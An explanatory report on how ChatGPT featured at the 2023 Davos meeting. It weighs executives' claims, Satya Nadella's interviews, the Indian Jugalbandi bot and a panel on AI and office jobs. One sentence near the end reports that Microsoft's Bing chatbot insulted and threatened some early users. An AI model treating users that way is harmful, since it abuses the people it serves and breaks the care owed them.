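# ChatGPT at the World Economic Forum in Davos, January 2023

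## How ChatGPT came to dominate the technology talk in Davos

The World Economic Forum is a Swiss-based organisation that brings business, political and other leaders to the Alpine town of Davos each January. Its 2023 Annual Meeting began on 16 January, about seven weeks after OpenAI, a San Francisco start-up, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT became the main technology topic of the week. Executives told reporters that they used it for emails and speeches, and Microsoft, which had already put $1 billion into OpenAI, announced that week that it would sell ChatGPT to its cloud-computing customers. Most of the record consists of remarks made to reporters or on stage, many by people whose businesses stood to gain.

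### The Forum and its meeting

Klaus Schwab, a German engineer and economist, founded the Forum in 1971. The Annual Meeting makes no binding decisions; people go for the speeches, panels and private meetings. The theme for 2023 was "Cooperation in a Fragmented World". On 10 January, the organisers announced that more than 2,700 leaders from 130 countries would attend, including 52 heads of state or government (World Economic Forum, *Cooperation in a Fragmented World*, 2023). It was the first winter meeting in three years because of the pandemic.

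The Forum usually records and publishes official sessions, which are the events on its own programme, but some are closed to the press. Under the rules in the World Economic Forum's *Annual Meeting Preliminary Programme*, participants in a closed session may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Anything leaders said about ChatGPT in those sessions is therefore either missing from the public record or unattributed.

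Companies and news outlets run side events in Davos during the same week, outside the official programme and often with a sponsor. Consulting firms and technology companies rent shops on the Promenade, the main street, and turn them into showrooms, according to an Associated Press report in Central Maine a year after the 2023 meeting. One side event in 2023 was GZERO Media's *Live From Davos 2023* (2023), a discussion of the risks and rewards of AI, produced in partnership with Microsoft and livestreamed on 19 January. The Forum also developed some sessions of the official programme with CNN and Axios, according to notes in a table of the programme from the French news site Mediapart (2023). Both outlets also reported on the meeting.

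### How ChatGPT writes, and why it errs

ChatGPT is a form of generative AI, software that produces new text, images, code or other content from a request in plain language. In January 2023 it ran on GPT-3.5, a large language model, which is a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. After the model makes a prediction in training, the training program adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the correct continuation slightly more probable. To answer a question, the finished model calculates how probable each possible next piece is, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A brochure from the Université Paris Dauphine – PSL describes the result as a sentence built one word after another. OpenAI also had people rank sample answers and trained the model towards the ones they preferred, which is why ChatGPT replies to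 a question instead of continuing it. This procedure never checks a statement against a source. The most probable continuation is usually true when the training text covers a subject thoroughly, but when coverage is thin, the model still produces something with the form of an answer, such as a date or a book title, in the same fluent tone. A false statement presented as fact in this way is called a hallucination.

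### The mood of the week

Dastin (2023) reported for Reuters on 17 January that business leaders "can't stop talking about a chatbot from San Francisco", in *Davos 2023 CEOs buzz about ChatGPT-style AI at World Economic Forum*. Two days later, Axios' *ChatGPT is the talk of Davos* told readers to forget crypto and blockchain, which had filled such conversations in earlier years. It quoted the unnamed head of a major technology company, who knew how language models worked but would not have predicted their importance six months earlier. Around 20 January, CNN's *Davos CEOs are using ChatGPT to write work emails* (2023) described a debate that had captivated many senior executives, often after they had tried the tool themselves.

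That last detail partly explains the excitement. According to the Dauphine brochure, there were more than a hundred language models, and companies and universities had been working on them for more than 20 years. Jeff Maggioncalda, chief executive of the online-course company Coursera, told The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, that the earlier models were weaker and that it was engineers who used them, because people could reach them only through a programming interface (Alrawi, 2023, *AI chatbot to 'change education for ever', CEO says at Davos*). ChatGPT needed only a web browser, so chief executives who couldn't program could try it themselves. It had a million users in its first week, and when the newspaper tried the site on a Monday evening, it was full.

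The slump in crypto had also left room for another technology to dominate the talk. The Forum's description of a session on crypto regulation mentions the "boom and bust" in those markets and the volatility of 2022. It helped, too, that Microsoft made its ChatGPT announcement as the meeting opened, while it was considering a larger investment in OpenAI, and that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave two public interviews in Davos that week.

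Alongside the enthusiasm, Axios reported worries about misinformation and bias, and general agreement that the systems needed big improvements because they were so often "confidently wrong". Hanzade Dogan, chair of the Turkish e-commerce company Hepsiburada, said on a panel that AI could make legal help and health care far cheaper, but that it could be "the dystopia of our world" if people got it wrong.

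The three accounts describe the same mood, but they are weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because each reporter spoke mainly to executives in the same small town over the same few days. The Axios reporter also moderated two of the Forum's panels, including the week's last one on the subject, about AI and office jobs. None of the reporters counted conversations or surveyed participants.

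### What executives said they did with it

Maggioncalda gave the fullest account of using ChatGPT. He told CNN that it had left him "dumbstruck" at first and was now part of his daily routine. He used it for emails and for speeches, for which he specified a "friendly, upbeat, authoritative" tone. He also used it to break down strategic questions, including how Coursera should use tools like ChatGPT. He felt his productivity was "way higher". Coursera had 113 million registered learners at the end of September 2022, and he wanted to build generative AI into its courses during 2023, so his show of enthusiasm was also advance publicity.

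Christian Lanng, who ran the digital supply-chain platform Tradeshift, also wrote emails with ChatGPT and claimed that nobody had noticed. That is hard to assess, since a recipient who did notice might not have told the chief executive. He had also given it some accounting work of a kind for which Tradeshift paid an expensive professional-services firm. This would have been a better test, but CNN's report does not include the task, the error rate or any decision to drop the firm. Lanng was interested partly as a customer hoping for lower bills and partly as a seller of software that could take on more office work.

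Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which protects websites against attack and sells cloud services, described a use closer to production. In the full text of Dastin's story in the Deccan Herald, Prince said Cloudflare was using generative AI to write code on Workers, its platform for running software, and was looking at whether it could answer questions from non-paying customers faster. He said the technology was good enough to be a junior programmer. Cloudflare earns money when developers run more code, so it benefits when code is cheaper to write. Prince gave no figure for how much code the system had written or how much of it his engineers kept.

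The same story describes the only large-scale business use in these reports. CarMax, an American used-car dealer, had used technology from Microsoft and OpenAI to produce thousands of summaries of customer reviews. Summarising is a relatively safe task for a language model because the facts are already in the text it receives, and a person can check the summary against that text. Drafting emails is similar because the sender knows what the message should say. Accounting is different, and the only support for the claim about it was one sentence from Lanng.

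Gautam Adani, the Indian billionaire whose conglomerate runs ports, power plants and data centres, admitted after the meeting to "some addiction" to ChatGPT but did not say what he used it for.

### What they expected of it

The predictions went well beyond the reported uses. Maggioncalda told The National that teachers and students would discover by June that learning "will never be the same again", and that any assessment based on a written response would change immediately. He expected software that could cut a one-hour course to 20 minutes, write multiple-choice questions from a transcript and act as a private tutor. All of these would lower Coursera's costs or improve what it sold. He also named effects unfavorable to his business, above all cheating, and worried that people who stopped writing might become less agile thinkers.

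Maggioncalda made a broader forecast to CNN, that anyone who did not use the technology would "shortly be at a severe disadvantage". But a year later, Reuters' *AI buzzes Davos, but CEOs wrestle with how to make it pay* cited a survey of 1,400 senior executives by the consultancy BCG, in which about 90 per cent were waiting for generative AI to move beyond the hype or were running only limited experiments and pilots. The survey concerned companies, and Maggioncalda may have been thinking of individuals, for whom the reporting gives no comparable figure. His guess that people would look back at the end of 2023 and say that this was what the year had been about was more accurate. At the next meeting, the Washington Post's *The Davos elite embraced AI in 2023. Now they fear it*, carried by IOL, called ChatGPT the "breakout star" of the previous one.

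Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, told Reuters that a machine able to generate results by itself was "basically obviously useful for war". He said the country that advanced fastest in AI would "define the law of the land", and that it was worth asking what part technology would play in a conflict with China. Palantir's software helps governments follow the movements of armies, so a government that accepts Karp's argument has a reason to buy more from the company. Karp reported no military use of ChatGPT or anything like it, and OpenAI's rules at the time prohibited military use. In January 2024 OpenAI removed the explicit ban on "military and warfare" use from its policy but kept a ban on using its service to cause harm, according to a report by The Intercept summarised in *Davos looks like an AI conference* (Oreskovic, 2024).

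Adani reached a similar conclusion about China by comparing generative AI to computer chips. In a post after the meeting, Adani (2023) called generative AI the "buzzword" of the event and the release of ChatGPT a transformational moment, with "astounding capabilities as well as comical failures". He wrote that an early lead in chip design and production had put the United States ahead of the rest of the world and had later led to guided weapons. He thought generative AI held the same potential and dangers, and that the race was on because Chinese researchers had published twice as many academic papers on AI in 2021 as American ones. Paper counts are a loose guide to who can build the best systems, and ChatGPT came from an American company. Adani's business interest was less direct than Karp's. Much of his post argued that India would gain trade as China and the United States drew apart, and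 his group was among the companies best placed to profit from that.

The investor Jim Breyer told Axios that the largest commercial application of AI would be precision medicine, meaning treatment fitted to the individual patient. He had invested in a dozen companies working on AI in health care.

### The session called "Generative AI"

The Forum held an official session on generative AI on the afternoon of 17 January. According to the session's description, the panel would discuss what the technology meant for industries and how it would shift the debate between augmentation, where a system helps a person do a task, and automation, where the system does the task instead. Reuters reported that morning that the French minister Jean-Noël Barrot planned to take part with an executive from Sony.

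The preliminary programme lists Barrot as the minister-delegate for the digital transition and the Sony executive as Hiroaki Kitano, the group's chief technology officer. It also lists Refik Anadol, an artist who makes installations with machine learning, and Priya Lakhani, the founder of Century Tech, a British company that sells AI-based teaching software. Azeem Azhar, who runs the research and newsletter business Exponential View, was to moderate. He also took part in the GZERO Media discussion two days later. The final line-up may have differed, since programmes in Davos change up to the last minute.

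The World Economic Forum's page for the session, *Generative AI* (2023), has a 47-minute recording but no written summary. The reports from Reuters, Axios and CNN quote nothing from the session, even though everybody was supposedly talking about its subject that week. A month later, on 20 February, Barrot told the radio station France Info that ChatGPT was a fascinating tool but in its present state no more than an "approximate parrot", according to the Spanish news agency EFE's *ChatGPT, un loro aproximado para el responsable francés de Transición Digital*. He also wanted schools to introduce it gradually. The recording may show whether he had said the same in Davos.

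### How dominant the subject was

Axios (2023) wrote on 21 January that the latest AI systems had "dominated the tech conversation" in Davos, but technology was a modest part of the meeting. The Forum's programme had five pillars: energy and food, inflation and debt, the troubles of industry, social vulnerability, and geopolitical risk. New technology came under industry, and AI had no pillar of its own.

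Of the 237 items in Mediapart's table, five have AI in the title and five more mention it only in the description, about 4 per cent in total. Two of the five titles concern climate adaptation and wildfires, and a third is about responsible investment. The other two, "Generative AI" and the closing-day panel "AI and White-Collar Jobs", were on the kind of system that people were discussing in the corridors. The word ChatGPT does not appear in the table. Ukraine appears in five titles and energy in eight, while Mediapart marked more than 40 items as related to climate, using a generous standard that included an awards ceremony. The metaverse, a shared virtual world that technology companies had promoted heavily since 2021, still appears in three titles. The count is approximate because Mediapart does not explain how it compiled the table, which omits some small events from the preliminary programme,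 including a tour of Anadol's exhibition.

The low number is probably due to timing. ChatGPT was less than two months old, and a meeting with dozens of heads of government takes longer than that to plan. The official programme reflected what the Forum had expected its guests to care about, and their interests had since shifted. Even so, participants who wrote up the whole week did not put AI first. John Stackhouse of the Canadian bank RBC was on his seventh visit. His report, *The MehMeh-conomy & Matterhorn-sized risks* (Stackhouse, 2023), draws twelve themes from the meeting, beginning with the end of three decades of open trade and the prospect of a dull year for growth. Its "hottest topic" was the American Inflation Reduction Act, whose $370 billion in clean-energy subsidies had alarmed the Europeans. Generative AI appears in the twelfth theme, where Stackhouse calls it and ChatGPT "star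 attractions". A bank might be expected to focus on the economy, but Kay Firth-Butterfield, a member of the Forum's executive committee, had a professional interest in AI, and the summary of her podcast conversation, EqualAI's *Davos in Review*, still places generative AI only "among the hottest topics". Adani listed it third, after new alliances between states and the energy crisis.

Press accounts make a convincing case that ChatGPT dominated the talk about technology in Davos, but the meeting as a whole focused on the war in Ukraine, energy prices and the risk of recession.

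AI took up much more of the official programme in January 2024. Digital Watch's *AI and Digital @ WEF 2024 in Davos* (2024) lists "Artificial Intelligence as a Driving Force for the Economy and Society" as one of four official themes, and Oreskovic cites a New York Times count of more than two dozen sessions directly about AI, compared with five titles the year before. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came for the first time and drew what the Associated Press called "rock star crowds". AI also became a focus of the rented storefronts on the Promenade, which crypto and blockchain companies had dominated in recent years. This change seems to have come about a year after the shift in conversation. Digital Watch's *World Economic Forum 2025 at Davos* (2025) counted 75 sessions for January 2025, but that figure covers digitalisation in general as well as AI.

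Some of the executives had since become less enthusiastic. Prince, who in 2023 had compared the technology to a junior programmer, told Reuters in January 2024 that the coming months might feel like an "AI letdown". Everyone could build impressive demonstrations, he said, "but where's the real value?" Victor Riparbelli, head of the AI video company Synthesia, gave a more technical reason for the hesitation. He saw no clear path to ending hallucinations, and thought that chat-based AI suited "low stakes, not business-critical use cases". Most of the uses executives had described in 2023, such as writing emails and speeches, were low-stakes.

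## Satya Nadella's two interviews

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, spoke on stage with Matt Murray, editor-in-chief of The Wall Street Journal, on 17 January and with Klaus Schwab the next day. The newspaper released the first conversation as an episode of its podcast, The Journal, and several outlets quoted from it. The second was an official session, and the World Economic Forum published a full recording of it and a transcript made with speech-recognition software.

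### Microsoft's stake

Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, as MSPoweruser noted that week, and press reports in January 2023 described talks on investing a further $10 billion. Nadella told Schwab that two and a half years earlier, Microsoft had started building a supercomputer in Azure, its cloud-computing business, to train OpenAI's large models.

On 16 January, the day before the first interview, Microsoft opened the Azure OpenAI Service to business customers generally, after previously offering it by invitation only. The service lets companies pay Microsoft to use OpenAI's models in their own software. AIwire's *Microsoft Announces GA of Azure OpenAI Service with Plans to Add ChatGPT* (2023) lists GPT-3.5 for text, Codex for computer code and DALL-E 2 for images. Customers still had to apply and describe how they planned to use the service, according to VentureBeat. ChatGPT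 was to be added "soon".

Nadella arrived in Davos with a new product to sell to people like those in the audience. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft makes Azure OpenAI Service generally available* (2023) reports that he told the Journal every Microsoft product would get some of the same AI capabilities.

### A new curve and a new platform

Schwab began with the S-curve, a graph in which a technology's performance or use rises slowly, then steeply, and flattens as the technology matures. Nadella said the industry was on two such curves. Some technologies were mature, and companies now had to use them, as Unilever had done by simulating its factories on a computer to save energy and water. He said AI was at the beginning of a new curve and would be "revolutionary".

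Nobody can draw the curve until later, because a technology that is about to take off looks much like one that is about to stall. In the same interview, Nadella discussed a virtual meeting place that Microsoft was building with the Forum and called immersive meetings in the metaverse "pretty game changing", but most people who meet remotely still use ordinary video calls.

He had two more specific reasons for his confidence in AI. One was that he saw the current generation of AI as the same type of "platform shift" as mobile phones and cloud computing, which he dated to 2007 and 2008 and which had taken about 15 years to become mainstream. A platform is a technology on which other companies build their own products. The other reason was the pace of improvement. He called the progress from GPT-3 through GPT-3.5 to "what's coming" non-linear, and said that the models were showing "emergent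 capability", meaning that a newer model could do things its predecessor couldn't do at all.

Nadella offered no test results for this. Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-4 and reported that it scored in around the top tenth of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in around the bottom tenth. That is a big jump, but two models' scores on one exam don't establish the shape of a curve.

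Nadella told Schwab that a month earlier he would not have expected to talk about AI so much in Davos. Microsoft had been working with OpenAI for years, but he was surprised by the public's interest, which he credited to ChatGPT. Schwab then asked who in the room had tried ChatGPT and congratulated the audience on its "sophistication".

### Copilots and safety by design

Schwab also raised the fear that AI would dehumanise people. Nadella answered with GitHub Copilot, a Microsoft product that suggests code while a programmer types. He liked the name because it "helps put the pilot in charge". This is the idea of augmentation, but a hurried programmer may still accept suggestions without reading them, and an employer may use a good tool to manage with fewer programmers. Nadella's other example, an Indian farmer who told a chatbot to complete a task for him, was closer to automation.

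Nadella said that safety, too, should be considered "right at the design time". He said the programming interfaces Microsoft had launched that week had built-in protections against harmful content and for the context in which customers used them, but that "a lot of work" remained. Content filters of this kind can catch abusive or violent text, but they do little about hallucinations, because a false date or an invented court case looks harmless.

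### Jobs, surplus and layoffs

In the Journal interview, Nadella accepted that worries about displaced knowledge workers were real. Sudhaman (2023), reporting for the trade publication PRovoke Media, quotes him as saying that countries now understood better than in the first phase of globalisation that social cohesion depends on jobs. He called the pace of change "unforgiving" and expected experts in the previous era's AI to find it hardest to adapt. But he had concluded from productivity figures that the world needed the technology. "Let's create that economic surplus and then talk about how to distribute it," he said.

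The argument for this order is that a stagnant economy has little to share. One objection is that how a surplus arises partly determines who gets it. If a company makes its gain by employing fewer people, its shareholders already have the money when discussion of how to share it begins, and the former employees have less bargaining power than before. A day later, however, Nadella agreed with Schwab that growth had to be equitable, and said that people would have to think about how it was spread "at the core".

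Just before that exchange, Schwab had asked whether the recent layoffs meant the technology industry's business model was ending. He did not mention Microsoft, which announced its own cuts that day, 18 January. In *Focusing on our short- and long-term opportunity*, a memo to employees, Nadella (2023) said the company would eliminate 10,000 jobs, fewer than 5 per cent of the total, by the end of March. It would take a $1.2 billion charge for severance, changes to its hardware range and the consolidation of office leases.

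On stage he gave no number. He said that demand was returning to normal after the rapid growth of the pandemic and that technology companies, too, would have to "do more with less". Microsoft gave its regulator similar reasons, citing "macroeconomic conditions and changing customer priorities", according to O'Brien (2023) of the Associated Press. Neither the memo nor the quoted filing attributes the cuts to AI doing employees' work. The memo describes AI as the "next major wave of computing", and Microsoft was then moving money and staff towards its strategic priorities. If AI contributed to the layoffs, it more likely did so through the company's budget than by replacing employees.

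### Karpathy's 80 per cent

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, tweeted at the end of 2022 that GitHub Copilot wrote about 80 per cent of his code. Nadella repeated this to Schwab and said that Karpathy now had "80% leverage". He did not mention that Karpathy had said in the same tweet that the code was about 80 per cent accurate.

Karpathy's number is a share of the code. Productivity is output per hour, and typing code is only part of a programmer's work. Suppose typing takes a quarter of the working day, and deciding what to build, reading, testing and meetings take the rest. If Copilot removes 80 per cent of the typing time, it saves 20 per cent of the day. If checking its suggestions then takes 5 per cent of the day, the same work takes 85 per cent of the original time, and productivity rises by about 18 per cent (1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.18). A programmer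 who only typed and never checked anything would finish in a fifth of the time, a gain of 400 per cent. For a gain of 80 per cent, working time would have to fall by 44 per cent. Karpathy published no times, so nobody can calculate his gain from the tweet.

Other users were more restrained. A developer who blogs as thesephist found that Copilot made the job "slightly easier", though reviewing and rejecting a suggestion sometimes took a few extra seconds.

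Karpathy's later figures also show how much the result depends on what is counted. In January 2026 he wrote that he had gone from about 80 per cent manual coding in November to 80 per cent agents in December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. Agents are AI systems that carry out a whole programming task in many steps. By this measure, Karpathy was still coding mostly by hand three years after he had credited Copilot with most of his code in 2022.

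### The Indian farmer

Nadella told both interviewers about a demonstration he had seen in India in early January. In the version he gave Schwab, a farmer described in a local language what he needed from a government programme. A bot directed him to a website, but the farmer refused and asked the bot to do it for him, which it did. Nadella said he had never seen a technology spread like this. He said parts of the world were still waiting for the industrial revolution after 250 years, whereas a model from the American West Coast had reached an Indian village within months.

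Nadella did not say in Davos who had built the demonstration. MediaNama's *What is India's translation tech* quotes him as saying on 7 February that he had seen it in Mumbai and that India's electronics ministry had built it. According to Neowin, an official also told the Indian Express that Nadella had seen a model of a WhatsApp bot that the ministry's translation team, Bhashini, was developing. In a 2024 video on Dailymotion, Nadella called what he had seen Jugalbandi. OpenNyAI (a group that applies AI to law and justice), AI4Bharat (a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras) and the consultancy Thoughtworks built that bot together, using Bhashini for translation. The ministry probably showed him an early version of the same system, though these accounts don't establish who assembled it.

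Lall (2023), in *Heard the one about the Indian farmer and the AI bot?*, noted that Microsoft owned part of OpenAI. The company also had links to the Indian side. According to Microsoft's *With help from next-generation AI, Indian villagers gain easier access*, published in spring 2023, it had helped to fund AI4Bharat, and Pratyush Kumar, one of the centre's two lead investigators, was a principal researcher at Microsoft Research India. Not all of the work was done within months. Vinod Sankaranarayanan said on the Thoughtworks podcast that his team had spent two and a half years extending its speech technology to 22 languages. The new language model was useful to someone who spoke only Hindi because that technology already existed.

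Jugalbandi works as a chain of models. A villager sends a voice message on WhatsApp, a speech-recognition model turns it into text, and another model translates the text into English. The system then searches descriptions of welfare schemes. The developers had copied these from a government website and used software to convert each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The system converts the villager's question in the same way, finds the descriptions whose numbers are closest, and passes them to an OpenAI model, which uses them to write an answer. The system translates the answer into the villager's language, and a synthetic voice reads it out.

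Nadella said a developer had "trained" the model on all of the Indian government's documents. Microsoft's article also mentions fine-tuning, a form of extra training. But Prathamesh Kalamkar, the Thoughtworks data scientist who described the lookup on the podcast, worked on the system and gave a much more detailed account. Lookup supplies the relevant text with each question, without changing the numbers inside the model as training would. Developers can therefore add a scheme by adding a document, and the model is less likely to make something up, although it may still misread the text it receives.

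The model was probably GPT-3.5. Nadella says "ChatGPT" in the transcript, but the caption to the World Economic Forum's video of the same passage, *Satya Nadella on How ChatGPT is Helping Villagers in India*, has "GPT". Developers could already use GPT-3.5, but they could not yet build on ChatGPT through OpenAI's official interface. Virtualization Review's *Azure OpenAI Service Opens Up, ChatGPT On Tap* (2023) reports that OpenAI was still promising to add it on 16 January. Nadella named GPT-3.5 when he told the story to developers in *Microsoft Build 2024* (2024). He also said then that he had "met" the farmer, whom he had described in Davos only as part of a demonstration.

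The least supported part of the story is that the bot completed the farmer's request. In February 2023 the ministry's bot could "only respond to simple queries", according to MediaNama (2023). Microsoft's article, written after villagers had started using Jugalbandi, still describes completing an application through such a bot as a theoretical possibility that would require connections to government computer systems. A farmer who had used Jugalbandi suggested that it might one day handle driving-licence applications. Nadella may have seen a simulation of the bot completing the request.

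Volunteers introduced the bot in Biwan, a village south of Delhi, in early April 2023, and it soon covered 10 languages and 171 of roughly 20,000 government programmes. A student used it to find a scholarship and applied for one. Kumar acknowledged that the models made errors and wanted people to report them. Microsoft did not publish how many villagers obtained a benefit with the bot's help. The bot's reach was also limited because 40 per cent of India's mobile subscribers had no smartphone in 2021, according to the ABA Journal.

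Jugalbandi later became a set of tools for building other bots, including one that helps migrant workers find housing. In *Ecosystem Development for Digital Public Goods*, Rathi and Banerjee describe a team that depended on outside models and had to choose between staying open source and becoming a business to cover its costs. OpenNyAI still publishes the code.

The Indian government has taken the same idea further with a separate chatbot, Kisan e-Mitra, which it launched in September 2023. Apolitical reports that it answers farmers' questions about eligibility and missing payments and uses Bhashini to handle languages. By December 2025 it had answered more than 9.3 million queries, according to India's Press Information Bureau. That count is better evidence of demand than a demonstration is, but it doesn't show how many answers were right.

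### What the Forum's press release changed

Many people will have learned of the Schwab interview from the World Economic Forum's same-day press release, *Satya Nadella Says AI Golden Age Is Here* (2023). Its headline also quotes Nadella as saying "It's Good for Humanity". Neither that phrase nor "golden age" appears in the transcript. Both are also missing from Tobin's *Davos 23*, an edited version on the Forum's website, but that version is shorter and wrongly expands GPT as "General Purpose Technology" instead of "generative pre-trained transformer". Speech-recognition software makes mistakes, so only the recording can show whether Nadella used either phrase. But it would be odd for the software to miss both and produce sensible sentences everywhere else.

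The release differs from the transcript in other places, and in two of them it overstates a claim. It turns Karpathy's 80 per cent of code into a coder who "improved their productivity by 80%". It also quotes Nadella as saying that Microsoft "will achieve quantum supremacy", the point at which a quantum computer does something that no ordinary computer practically can. In the transcript, he says that Microsoft is trying to go beyond that and build a general-purpose machine, which is "still a ways away". The release gives 2050 as the date by which Microsoft aimed to remove more carbon than it emitted, but Schwab had said 2030, which was the company's actual target. The release also omits the question about layoffs.

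These errors may come from someone writing quickly from notes, but they still spread because news agencies use press releases. The next day, the Indian agency ANI reported in *Satya Nadella says golden age of Artificial Intelligence is here*, published by ThePrint, that Nadella "believes" the golden age is under way.

### What followed

Nadella's forecast about Microsoft's own products was the easiest to fulfil because he ran the company. Microsoft announced an extension of its OpenAI partnership later in January, and an AI-powered Bing search engine and Edge browser in February (Microsoft, 2023). A preview of ChatGPT came to Azure in March, and Copilots for office and business software followed. The promise of safety by design was harder to keep. Some early users received insults and threats from the Bing chatbot, and within ten days of the launch Microsoft limited each conversation to five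 questions.

Nadella discussed the distribution of the gains again in Davos on 20 January 2026, in a conversation with Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment company BlackRock and interim co-chair of the Forum. Angelo (2026) noted in Fortune that Nadella had seldom talked publicly about whether AI was a financial bubble. This time he said that AI's benefits had to be "much more evenly spread" for it not to be one, according to The Irish Times' *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (2026). It would be a "telltale sign" of a bubble if only technology companies gained. He also warned that the industry would lose the "social permission" to use scarce energy unless AI improved people's lives, TechRadar reported. His proposed tests were better health care and education, a more efficient public sector and more competitive companies of every size,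 according to heise online's *Microsoft CEO Nadella*.

In 2023 Nadella wanted to create the surplus first and discuss its distribution afterwards. Three years later he treated wide distribution as necessary for the boom to last. He was still confident that AI would "bend the productivity curve" and bring "local surplus" around the world, but his reported remarks from the session were a forecast and didn't include a measurement of how far this had happened. Microsoft's interest had not changed much, since companies outside the technology industry can benefit from AI only by using it, and many of them would buy it from Microsoft.

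## The panel on AI and office jobs

Nadella had accepted earlier in the week that worries about displaced knowledge workers were real. On the morning of 20 January, the last day of the meeting, the Forum held an official session on the subject, "AI and White-Collar Jobs". According to the World Economic Forum's *AI and White Collar Jobs* (2023), the panel was to discuss whether people were overstating the effects of recent AI or "a new disruptive era for knowledge workers" was near. Despite the early hour, some of the audience had to stand. One reason for the interest, according to Axios, was that earlier automation had targeted entry-level jobs, while ChatGPT and similar systems also worried knowledge workers, up to top executives.

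### The speakers

Ina Fried, chief technology correspondent of Axios, moderated the panel. Mihir Shukla co-founded and runs Automation Anywhere, a Californian company that sells software bots for office processes such as handling invoices. Martin Sorrell founded the advertising group WPP and now chairs a younger competitor, S4Capital. Lauren Woodman heads DataKind, a non-profit that helps other non-profits use data. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist, directs the Digital Economy Lab at Stanford University. He also co-founded Workhelix, a start-up that helps companies apply generative AI (Savchuk, 2023, *Generative AI Can Boost Productivity Without Replacing Workers*). Shukla and Brynjolfsson therefore both had a business interest in companies adopting AI, though Shukla's was much larger.

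The fullest account of the discussion is Global Geneva's *What’s the most exciting headline you can invent for WEF?*, by a writer who had worked on Forum events for 25 years. Personnel Today, a British trade magazine for human-resources managers, also covered it.

### How much of the work machines could do

Shukla said that software could now automate between 15 and 70 per cent of the work people do in front of a computer. For someone who spends 40 hours a week at a screen, that ranges from 6 hours, which would make the software a useful assistant, to 28 hours, which is most of the job. He named no study, and it is unclear from either account whether the range reflected differences between occupations or his own uncertainty.

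He did not expect companies to shrink as a result. He said a mortgage lender that can answer a customer in three minutes instead of 30 days processes more loans and gains market share. He also estimated that about 20 per cent of the 100 million processes his company ran had previously been impossible or too expensive for anyone to do, and that this share would reach 30 to 40 per cent in three or four years. New services can create work, but a lender that gains market share takes it from other lenders, whose employees then have less to do.

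Brynjolfsson, by contrast, said that he and his colleagues had looked at 950 occupations and "did not find a single one where machine learning ran the table", that is, could do every task. Radiologists, for example, have 26 distinct tasks, which include reading images, coordinating care with other doctors and sometimes administering sedation. About five years earlier, there had been a well-known forecast that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there were now more of them.

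The count behind this claim is based on O*NET, a US government database that divides each occupation into tasks and links the tasks to about 2,000 more general work activities. The researchers scored each activity with 23 questions, each answered from 1 (very unsuitable for machine learning) to 5 (very suitable), according to an essay from the Hoover Institution. The questions covered, for example, whether data were available, whether a machine could read the results and how serious a mistake would be. The researchers then combined the scores for 18,112 tasks into scores for 950 occupations. People recruited on a crowdsourcing website answered the questions, and the occupations scored between 2.83 and 3.91, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026).

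These scores are people's judgments of how suitable the work looked, not results from running a machine on the tasks. The range is also narrow partly because of averaging, since an occupation with two dozen varied tasks will rarely score close to 1 or 5. In *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) concluded that "few occupations are fully automatable", which is a little more cautious than what Brynjolfsson said on stage. They did this work more than four years before ChatGPT was released.

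Even a perfect count of the tasks software can take over would not show how many people have jobs, because an employer can cut staff without automating a whole occupation. Suppose ten people do the same job and software takes over tasks that fill 40 per cent of their time. Six people can now do the original work. If demand stays flat, the employer needs only six people, but if lower prices or faster service raise demand by two-thirds, it needs ten. The task count is the same in both cases, and it leaves out any new tasks the technology creates.

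### Electricity and wages

Brynjolfsson expected the restructuring of work to take time. He said electricity took about 30 years to bring significant productivity benefits because companies had to reinvent the factory and the office. Many factories at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the old layout. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work.

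The comparison with electricity helps explain why a powerful technology can be missing from productivity statistics for years. It is also hard to disprove, because its supporters can blame any disappointing result before the 2050s on an unfinished redesign. A chatbot also needs much less new equipment than an electric factory did. Brynjolfsson was surprised by how quickly his call-centre study showed a benefit. He told Savchuk that performance had taken off within a few months, without the usual dip. But that tool fitted into an existing job, and the electricity argument concerns gains that require a different way of working.

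Brynjolfsson argued that a tool's effect on wages depends on whether it augments work or automates it. Economists call a tool that makes a person's work more valuable a complement, and one that does the work instead a substitute. He said that complements tend to raise wages and substitutes to lower them, and that most tools in history had been complements, which was why wages had risen fiftyfold in 200 years. Fried objected that most of the benefits had not gone to ordinary people. Brynjolfsson replied that this was true only of the past 20 years and called it "the grand challenge of the next decade".

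His rule is reasonable as a tendency, but the same tool can belong in both categories. A program that drafts contracts may let a senior lawyer take on more clients while doing what a trainee used to do. Employment also depends on demand. If each employee produces twice as much and customers don't want more, the employer needs fewer people, even though the tool complements everyone who stays.

Brynjolfsson thought it would be "downright dangerous" for now to use generative AI without a human in the loop, meaning a person who checks the output before it takes effect. The journalist Camilla Cavendish asked from the audience how to keep the people doing this work from becoming demoralised. He admitted this was a "pernicious problem". The safety driver in Google's driverless car had started to nod off, so a second driver had to watch the first. He preferred to reverse the roles, as in a Toyota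 system that intervenes only when the human driver is about to crash.

### The doubts on stage

Sorrell suspected that the others were assuming the upper layers of a company would be safe. The "real issue", he said, was how far up the value chain automation would reach. His own example was a job near the bottom, that of media planners, who decide where an advertiser's money goes. He expected automation to end the big agencies' advantage in staff within five to seven years, between 2028 and 2030, so that clients would no longer depend on "a 25-year-old media planner or buyer who has limited experience". Sorrell's company competes with those agencies, so his prediction was also a sales argument.

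Woodman thought that automating processes mostly meant replacing workers, and that commercial pressure would push companies to do it too quickly, making existing inequalities worse. She said that 83 per cent of Americans were creditworthy but only 45 per cent had the complete documents for a mortgage, and that the rest needed a person's help. Shukla answered that AI could find these people and double the lenders' market. Going from 45 to 83 per cent would nearly double it. But a system that decides from documents will reject the applicants Woodman described unless the lender chooses to look for other evidence.

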